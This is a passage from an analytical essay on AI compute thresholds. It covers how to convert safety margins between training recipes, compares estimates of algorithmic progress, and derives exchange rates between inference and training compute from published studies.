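If the developer knows the ratio of exponents only to within 0.05, the error over these 3.5 OOM is 0.17 OOM, or a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The 1.2x margin could therefore be anywhere from 0.8x to 1.8x, so the developer could not tell whether its model had passed the threshold. It could reduce the error by repeating the comparison at 10²⁴ FLOP, closer to the size of the full run.

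In this notation, the earlier rule for converting a margin between two recipes becomes

M(new) = M(reference)^(a/a′)

If a′/a = 1.2, a 6x margin in old-recipe units is 6^(1/1.2), or about 4.45x, in new-recipe compute. A developer that assumed the margin was still 6x and planned a run five times as large as its last would cross the threshold without expecting to.

### An old or a current reference recipe

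Economists face a similar problem when they choose the base year of a price index. An index that uses an old basket of goods gives a different rate of inflation from one that uses today's basket, because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Both indexes are valid, but an inflation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which basket it uses. AI developers likewise move towards the scales at which their new methods save the most compute, and the same distance can be described as a 6x margin or a 4.45x margin.

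Using an old reference recipe puts margins from different years on one scale, though it requires extrapolating an obsolete method. A current recipe avoids most of that extrapolation, and its margins convert directly into the size of the next training run. But the unit then changes with every new recipe, so a reader comparing this year's margin with last year's may mistake a change of unit for a change in risk.

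The choice of reference recipe cannot move a model across a threshold, because a margin of 1 in one unit is also 1 in the other (1 raised to any power is 1). But it can decide whether the model satisfies a fixed buffer. If a policy requires a margin of at least 5x, the same model passes in old-recipe units (6x) and fails in new-recipe units (4.45x). A policy with a numerical buffer therefore needs to name its reference recipe, or the developer could pass by choosing an older one.

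The current recipe seems the better choice for planning the next run. A developer can still keep a long record by publishing one margin in both units at the changeover, as statistical offices do when they change the base year.

### Evidence that gains depend on scale

The best direct evidence on slopes comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained families of small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, on the same web text and fitted a loss curve to each family. They compared the older LSTM design with a modern Transformer and an early-style Transformer that lacked several later refinements.

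The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. With the LSTM as the reference, a′/a is 1.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies m by 2.4. A 6x margin in LSTM units is therefore 3.6x in modern Transformer compute. With the early-style Transformer as the reference, a 6x margin becomes 5.6x. This evidence suggests that the choice of Transformer recipe as the reference matters little, at least where the recipes differ only in refinements of this kind, but that a change of basic design makes a large difference.

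The efficiency gap grew within the experiments themselves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. (The Epoch AI post's slightly lower figures came from an earlier version of the paper.)

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, and estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360x. They split it into three factors:

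352 (Transformer in place of LSTM) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factor of 3.7 comes from the Hoffmann group's revision of the Kaplan rule. It also depends on scale, though not through a simple change of exponent. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for it that gives about 7 at 10²³ FLOP, twice the value at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain.

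The extrapolation is the weak part of the study because it goes almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. When the team held the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Better tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The experiments provide good evidence that the multiplier can depend on scale, but little evidence of its size in a frontier model.

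A developer that multiplies the gains from separately tested improvements can overstate its effective compute. When the team combined the changes it had tested, the gain over the LSTM was 7.9x, but multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, an overstatement by a factor of 2.7. If this error affects only the existing model, it is on the cautious side, because it makes the model look closer to the threshold. If it also inflates the forecast of the threshold, the two errors may cancel or the safety margin may come out too large.

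Some economists have begun to build scale dependence into their models. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists have accounted for labour and capital. In the usual model, effective compute is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The appendix calls this model misspecified and offers an extreme alternative:

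Effective compute = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. When T is below A, a breakthrough that multiplies A by ten changes nothing, but effective compute grows with the square of T. A developer in that position would use up a 6x margin with a training run only 2.45 times as large. The appendix treats the results of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments on such small models. It also suggests another explanation for the results, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing.

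The multiplier can also shrink with scale. This is most likely with better data, since careful filtering may help small models more than large ones because small models have less capacity to spare for poor text. If a′/a = 0.9, the multiplier halves when the run is a thousand times as large. A small test would then overstate the new recipe's benefit at larger scale.

### How fast algorithms have improved

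To know how long its margin will last, a developer also needs the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three well-known estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4x a year, and a study of prices found about 3x. The apparent agreement is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI's estimate is about training compute and the price study's is about the cost of running models.

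The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI and elsewhere analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to model size, data and date, and credited algorithms with the improvement that size and data did not explain. They estimated a gain of about 3x a year, or 22,000x over the whole period. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

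The main version of that model has fixed exponents. The team tried letting them change over time, but the effect was negligible. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, who changed the design while holding the data and the tuning method fixed. In the historical record, training compute grew by about 4x a year while methods improved, so it is hard to tell a method that gets better with scale from a steady stream of new methods. The experiments separate the two, so they deserve more weight on this point even though they are small. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from them that progress from 2012 to 2023 was 2.1x a year.

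The historical method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, a problem Ho himself describes in the Epoch AI post. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into an index of performance across many benchmarks. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that a model's position on the index rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, and that better methods raise the whole line. Their main estimate is about 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families, according to the table in the Epoch AI post.

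Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope of the line, which the team estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series. The logarithm of the yearly gain is the line's yearly rise divided by its slope, so if the true slope were a quarter lower, the same data would give a gain of 11x a year instead of 6x.

Unlike the other estimates, the fastest one measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's score falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post published in December 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level on a benchmark index, the author fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57x a year, which the post rounds to 60x, and the median is 16x. The data cover models from March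 2023 to September 2025.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40x reduction per year. But the newer model used many more tokens to answer, so some of the apparent saving in training came from using more compute for inference, which the estimate leaves out.

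Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the result is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the output of existing models, which is called distillation. The MIRI researcher therefore kept distilled models in the data, whereas Ho and colleagues dropped them from their main estimate. Both choices make sense, because distillation can help a company match an existing model, but there is no better model to distill from when the goal is to surpass them all.

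Critics of the post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result. When the author reran the analysis without those two models, the average was 44x and the median was still 16x. This answers the objection about outliers fairly well, at least for the median. But the slopes for individual levels still ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

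The Epoch AI post shows how this kind of method can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More plausibly, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

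The low end comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a controlled experiment from September 2026 by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author. They trained small models using many combinations of model recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and measured the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7x gain.

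Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. As in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7 = 44) would overstate the combined gain by about a factor of three. The post describes the two gains as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, but that does not mean the compute gains can be multiplied.

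The post gives several reasons why its result is lower than 3x a year. Some improvements help only in larger runs or with longer texts, and others reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it. The experiment also left out synthetic data and all training after pretraining. The low result is therefore weak evidence of slow progress at the frontier, but it supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. A reference recipe should thus specify the dataset as well as the model design. Otherwise, a developer could leave most of its gains out of effective compute and still claim to have followed the definition.

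| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Time to gain 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small controlled runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57x | 4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern methods against an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1x | 29 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute at equal performance, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 20 months |
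| Ho and colleagues | Position on a capability index, without distilled models | 6x | 12 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least compute to match an earlier score, with distilled models | 16x to 60x | 5 to 8 months |

The right rate depends on whose progress the margin is about. A developer planning its next run should use the gain of its new recipe over its current one. It can measure that gain, and no row in the table is a good substitute. The catch-up rate applies if the concern is that a smaller company will reproduce a dangerous ability after a leading developer has reached it.

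Averaging the rows would make little sense, because the same models can show different rates against different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of sparse Transformers whose training compute grows every year. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but is always 2x when measured against an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate is zero. A developer who applies the 63 per cent rate to a margin in current Transformer units will wrongly predict that better algorithms are using up the margin.

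The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the target level of performance. The 44x gain that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers works out at about 68 per cent a year, but *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the pace could vary by about a factor of ten with the target accuracy. Algorithms look less important when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, and more important when it is hard.

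A safety threshold is usually set at a level of ability that no model has reached yet. Hernandez and Brown tentatively argued that efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears than afterwards. They based this on the extremely large efficiency gains found in comparisons with much older systems, but did not measure the effect itself. If they are right, rates from established benchmarks will underestimate how quickly the compute needed for a new dangerous ability is falling, and the margin will run out sooner than estimated in the table.

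## Converting inference tokens and samples into training compute

A developer can't account for inference in effective compute by adding its FLOP to the training total. For the European Commission's example model, generating a 10,000-token answer takes about a billionth of the training compute. Generating a hundred times as many tokens would raise the total by only about 0.00001%. Yet on some tasks, a hundredfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute.

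Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, was surprised at how easily inference compute could replace more expensive training compute. He suggested that inference only has to improve the answer to one problem, while training has to improve performance across all the problems the model might be given.

Adding training and inference compute makes sense when a developer is deciding how to divide a budget between them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the FLOP for training to the FLOP for drawing a given number of answers, and finds that a developer who expects to draw many answers should train a smaller model on more data than the usual rules recommend. But effective compute measures what a system can do, so including inference in it requires converting inference compute into the amount of training compute that would have the same effect on capability.

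### Reading the exchange rate off a curve

The conversion starts with a single task, because extra inference helps much more on some tasks than on others. A tester takes several models made with the same recipe but different amounts of training compute, runs each at several inference budgets, picks a score, and finds the budget at which each model reaches it, if it can. Plotting these budgets against training compute on logarithmic axes gives the iso-capability curve for that score. The exchange rate r is the steepness of this curve, meaning the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference that replace one OOM of training compute.

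Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10,000 tokens per question to score 50 per cent, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 250,000. The smaller model saves 1 OOM of training and uses 25 times as many tokens, or 1.4 OOM more, so r is 1.4 in tokens. If a model then gets K times its previous inference, its effective compute rises by a factor of

K^(1/r)

The same formula, turned round, gives the increase in inference that would use up a margin M, which is M^r.

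| Exchange rate r | 10x inference is worth | 100x inference is worth | Inference that uses up a 6x margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x training | 100x training | 6x |
| 1.4 | 5.2x training | 27x training | 12x |
| 2 | 3.2x training | 10x training | 36x |

If a developer tests a model at 10,000 tokens per question and reports a 6x margin, a user who spends 120,000 tokens per question would reach the threshold at r = 1.4. The margin therefore needs a reference inference budget as well as a reference recipe. With I for the budget in use, I₀ for the reference budget and m for the compute multiplier of the training methods, the full expression is

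Effective compute = training FLOP × m × (I / I₀)^(1/r)

If the developer states the model's level and the threshold at the same budget, and both have the same exchange rate, the last factor cancels out of the margin. It doesn't cancel if the developer forecast the threshold from short answers and an attacker has enough compute to generate long ones.

K refers to inference per task. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of doubling output by running twice as many copies of a model. The extra copies produce more work of the same quality, so they add nothing to effective compute. According to the same article, training and inference can substitute for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

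A tester with little data can estimate r from two slopes. If the score rises by α points for each tenfold increase in training and by β points for each tenfold increase in inference, staying at the same score requires

r = α / β

A gain of 14 points from training and 10 from inference gives r = 14/10 = 1.4. This shortcut assumes that both relationships are linear, which is true only in the middle of a test's range.

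### Rates from games and early language models

Jones made an early measurement of the exchange rate using AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. He trained about 200 agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, so its inference compute depends on the size of the tree. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones used trees of 1 to 512 positions and found that a 10x increase in training compute could replace about a 15x increase in inference compute. That makes r about 1.18, so 10x inference compute is equivalent to about 7x training compute.

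*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended this experiment and found that the rate changed with the level of play. Weak agents needed a little over 1.6 OOM of inference to replace 1 OOM of training. Strong agents needed only 1.1 OOM to replace 1.6 OOM, which makes r about 0.7. A 10x increase in inference was therefore equivalent to about 4x the training compute for a weak player and 28x for a strong one. Because the exchange rate depends on the level of performance as well as the task, a developer that measures it far below a threshold may find a different rate at the threshold.

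Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far the exchange could go for several other techniques. They counted only the range where the rate stayed better than 6 to 1, so the rates in this table are averages over that range.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1.0 |
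| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2.0 |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 |

The rows for model size and pruning are of little use for safety margins. Developers use these techniques to reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute in training, and the models of 2023 were already trained with about the minimum compute needed for their performance. The remaining rows describe what someone can do with a finished model.

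For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that saving about 1 OOM of training compute would take 1 to 2 OOM of extra inference compute. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or break down into easier parts, they expected 2 to 3 OOM of extra inference to save about 2 OOM of training. They gave no figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because they found little data on its scaling. Their table therefore lacks the rate developers now need most, since today's reasoning models depend on chain of thought.

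Combining several techniques may save less than the product of their separate gains. In Hex, the savings from tree search and from changing the model's size added up almost fully on a logarithmic scale, but Villalobos and Atkinson considered this a special case. They thought techniques that work in the same way, such as tree search and repeated sampling, probably interfere with each other. They expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 OOM of training, except where answers are easy to check.

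Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared the performance of two systems given the same total FLOP. One was a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family that could revise its answers or search among them using a trained checker. The other was about 14 times as large and answered once. They tested both on high-school math competition problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them.

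How much extra inference the small model gets in such a match depends on how heavily people will use the model. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the large one costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token to run. Let R be the number of tokens the large model will write over its lifetime divided by the number of tokens in its training data. With the 6 and 2 FLOP rules for training and inference, the small model can write

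14 + 3 × 13 / R

times as many tokens for the same total. That is 404 times as many at R = 0.1, 53 times at R = 1 and 18 times at R = 10.

If the small model does better with 53 times the tokens, r in tokens must be below 1.5 on those problems (log 53 / log 14), and if it does worse, r must be above 1.5. The dividing line is 2.3 at R = 0.1 and 1.1 at R = 10. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference was often the better choice when R was low. When R was high, extra inference was still better on easy problems, but the larger model did better on hard ones. On the very hardest problems, extra inference helped very little. Within one mathematics test, the exchange rate can therefore range from near 1 to so high that extra inference is almost useless.

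The amount of inference needed also depends on the method. Snell and colleagues matched the usual approach (draw many answers and keep the one the checker rates highest) with about a quarter of the inference by fitting the settings of each method, revision or search, to the difficulty of the problem. This 4x reduction is 0.6 OOM, so if the usual approach needs 1.4 OOM of inference to replace 1 OOM of training, the better one needs only 0.8 OOM. The comparison makes inference look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers fine-tuned the small model for revising and checking. They also left out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 answers.

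Some later results seem to show savings in both training and inference compute. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that small models with a well-chosen search method beat much larger ones on mathematics while using less inference compute and 100 to 1,000 times less total FLOP. Taken literally, this would make r negative, but more plausibly the small and large models came from different training recipes and so don't lie on the same family of curves. Such a result is good evidence that a system using little compute can reach a high score, but it can't supply an exchange rate between inference and training compute.

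### Tokens and FLOP are different units

In a more recent fellowship project at MIRI, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) sorted published test results by the models' training compute, in bands half an OOM wide. Within each band, he grouped the results by the total number of tokens a model wrote during the test and averaged the ten best scores in each group. By this measure, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

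He gives the gap as 1.4 OOM, but the ratio of the two numbers is 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM. A gap of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25, and the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. With the corrected gap, using ten times the tokens is equivalent to 7.3x the training compute instead of 5.2x, and a user could exhaust a 6x margin with 8 times the tokens instead of 12.

Ruiloba Portilla notes that his result agrees with the 1 to 2 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. The corrected figure is also inside that range, but their range is in compute and his figure is in tokens. A smaller model uses fewer FLOP for each token, so the gap in FLOP is smaller than the gap in tokens:

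r in FLOP = r in tokens − OOM by which active parameters fall per OOM of training

To apply this, one has to know how many fewer parameters the smaller model has. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion as compute grows. Under that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters (the square root of ten). The 14.4x gap in tokens is then only about 4.5x in FLOP, or 0.66 OOM, which is below the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

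The rates of 1.16 and 0.66 describe the same improvement from 10x inference, but the first converts it to 7.3x training compute and the second to 33x. A model with 7.3 times the training compute would match the improvement using the original number of tokens. A model with 33 times the training compute would match it using the original inference FLOP, which produce fewer tokens because that model has 5.8 times as many parameters. A margin could therefore be wrong by a factor of 4.5 if it is unclear whether the reference budget is in tokens or FLOP. Tokens seem the better choice when a developer sets its test budgets in tokens, and FLOP are better for estimating what an attacker with a fixed number of chips could do.

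The assumption about model size is the weak point of the FLOP figure. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ by a factor of 9 in training compute but only by a factor of 1.4 in active parameters (3.6 billion against 5.1 billion), because both route each token through a small part of the network. If the models in the GPQA comparison followed the same pattern, r in FLOP would be about 1.0. The error could also go the other way. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink to 0.58 of their size each year relative to the compute-optimal rule. If the models in the lower band were on average a year newer, they would have about 5.5 times fewer parameters, and r would be about 0.4. Anyone who knows the actual parameter counts should use them instead of the rule.

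The token figure is also uncertain. Models in two half-OOM bands that start one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3, although averaging over several models makes the extremes unlikely. The training totals for most closed models are estimates by outsiders, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the errors in these estimates are large enough to affect the ratio.

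The comparison also includes models trained with different recipes, and newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. If most of the smaller models that reach 70 per cent are recent, better methods have reduced the tokens they need, and the true exchange rate for a fixed recipe is higher than 1.16.

The gpt-oss models avoid much of this problem because OpenAI released them on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose with more tokens between the low and high reasoning-effort settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more.

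The exchange rate r is α / β, so a difference in β changes it. If the larger model's rate on SciCode were 1 and training helped both models equally, the smaller model's rate would be 5.15. Ten times the tokens would then be worth 10x training for the larger model and 1.6x for the smaller one. Each slope rests on only two points, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But larger models gained more on harder tests, which fits what Snell and colleagues found. A developer that measures r on a small model and applies it to a large one may underestimate what inference adds to the large one.

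### Repeated samples and the need for a checker

A user can also spend inference on many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An even chance takes 69 attempts, and a 90 per cent chance takes 230.

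To convert attempts into training compute, a tester has to know how fast p rises with training. When p is small, the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/p, so

r in attempts = OOM by which p rises per OOM of training

If ten times the training raises p from 1 to 10 per cent, it replaces about ten times the attempts, and r is 1. If it raises p from 0.1 to 10 per cent, r is 2, the average Villalobos and Atkinson found for sampling when checking takes little compute. If it only doubles p, r is 0.3, and ten attempts are equivalent to about 2,000 times the training. The less training raises p, the more training compute a given number of attempts replaces. These rates assume attempts of equal length. Converting them to FLOP again requires subtracting the difference in model size.

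The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p. Suppose a model succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts on average because it has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 43 per cent of the problems, while the formula predicts 63 per cent. No number of attempts will take it past 50 per cent. The average success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a tester who wants to predict the effect of many attempts needs the success rate on each problem.

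At least one success in 100 attempts is useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. This is possible for formal proofs and for programs with automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest hacking and chip design as more consequential examples, since both involve a concrete goal in a formal system. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol has no such test, because trying one may take weeks and use up scarce materials. Two thresholds with the same 6x margin on single attempts may therefore have very different margins against a user who makes many attempts, and the margin is probably smaller for a cyber threshold than for one that involves laboratory work.

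A user with no checker at all has to choose an answer at random, and the chance of success stays at p however many answers the model writes. An imperfect checker gives an intermediate result. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

When p and f are both 1 per cent, the ceiling is about 50 per cent. If the checker accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, the ceiling is 9 per cent. In both cases it depends on the checker and not on the number of samples. Snell and colleagues had this kind of trouble with a checker trained on another model's solutions. Even simple sampling could turn up wrong answers that the checker rated highly.

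Villalobos and Atkinson measured the difference on results from AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. They estimated that sampling could replace about 3 OOM of training compute if the system could submit every program it wrote, but only 1 OOM if it had to choose ten. They had low confidence in the larger figure because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, performance levelled off even when every correct answer counted.

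*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidates and a judge picks one. In that model, extra samples beat extra training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. A developer should therefore state the exchange rate for samples together with the checker a realistic attacker would have. Using the rate for perfect checking on a task whose answers are hard to check will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

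### Counting reasoning gains twice

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through problems in a long chain of thought, so the models write many more tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the combined improvement from the training and the extra tokens as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to improve performance as much.

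One analysis fitted a curve of test score against pretraining compute for non-reasoning models from one developer. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond, the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1 was equivalent to about 9x more pretraining compute. Across models and tests, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

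The 10x already includes the effect of longer answers. Users can turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer inference. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally, or roughly 3.2x each on a logarithmic scale. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. If that increase was equivalent to 3.2x the training compute, r in tokens was between 2.0 and 2.6, well above the 1.16 from the GPQA comparison. The half attributed to training also includes some effect of longer answers, because the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off.

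Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 6 × 10²⁶. With a compute multiplier of 10 for reasoning, effective compute is 10²⁶ and the margin is 6x. If the developer then converts the model's long answers into training compute, it multiplies by another 3.2 and gets a margin of 1.9x. This counts the long answers twice, because the 10x already includes their effect. The developer can avoid the error by using the full 10x at the long budget and converting only inference beyond that, or by using 3.2x for the training alone and converting all the extra tokens.

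The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A developer that credits only the 3.2x for reasoning training and then tests with short answers will report a margin of 19x for a model that users can run with long answers. If a developer trains its next model on long answers, the FLOP used to generate them belong in the training count, and the improved model keeps the benefit even when it answers briefly.

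The gain from reasoning depends on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain, measured in training compute, was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The 10x figure is therefore a poor default for a dangerous ability whose gain from reasoning nobody has measured.

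### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and inference using two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument. Both charts show scores on a mathematics competition over about a 100x range of compute. The score rises from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with 100x the inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100x the reinforcement learning compute. At that slope, matching the effect of 100x inference would take 10,000x the reinforcement learning compute.

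On Ord's reading, half an OOM of inference (about 3.2x) replaces one OOM of reinforcement learning. This ratio doesn't apply to total training compute, so a developer that used it as r would be treating reinforcement learning as if it were all of training. If reinforcement learning makes up 1 per cent of the total, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 per cent to the total. If it makes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

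Epoch AI agrees that more inference often seems to be the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. But it doubts the 10,000x figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there are few data points, and the choice of algorithm can change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope doubled in the o1 chart, the 10,000x would fall to 100x and the difference between reinforcement learning and inference would disappear. Ord's later comparisons, from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, are broadly consistent with his reading, so he may well be right about OpenAI's early models, but that isn't enough to justify using the 10,000x figure in a safety margin for a model trained with newer methods.

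Epoch AI also points out that newer models quickly come to need fewer tokens for the same performance. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December, 8.6x fewer after eight months. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't yield an exchange rate. But a reference inference budget does need a date, because an attacker who couldn't afford the required tokens one year may be able to afford them the next, even if the price per token doesn't fall.

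### Whether inference can lift a 10²⁴ FLOP model to 10²⁷

Ord's wider worry is that inference could make training-compute thresholds ineffective. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb:

Effective OOM = OOM of pretraining + 0.7 × OOM of inference

The 0.7 corresponds to r = 1.43. In the essay's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times its usual inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the example rounds up slightly. If the worry is correct, a model trained with a tenth of the compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk could still perform far above that level. At r = 1.43, 27 times the usual inference would make up the tenfold difference in training compute.

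*The Inference Gap*, a conference paper on AI governance, argues that under both the EU's AI Act and developers' safety policies, a developer could combine a training run below the threshold with enough inference to reach frontier-level abilities without triggering the stricter rules.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the exchange rate. The essay's rate of 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 OOM of training per OOM of inference. At a rate of 0.5, the amplified model would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and at a rate of 1, like one trained with 10²⁸ FLOP. The table below applies the measured rates to the same example and shows how large an increase in inference each measurement covered.

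| Measurement | Inference counted in | r | Inference increase covered | 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10,000x inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | FLOP | 1.18 | 512x | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, code with cheap checking | FLOP | 2.0 | 1,000,000x, partly extrapolated | 10²⁶ |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, code with expensive checking | FLOP | 1.45 | 28x | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond (corrected) | Tokens | 1.16 | 14x | 3 × 10²⁷ |
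| Epoch AI, Claude with extended thinking | Tokens | 2.0 to 2.6 | 10x to 20x | 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |

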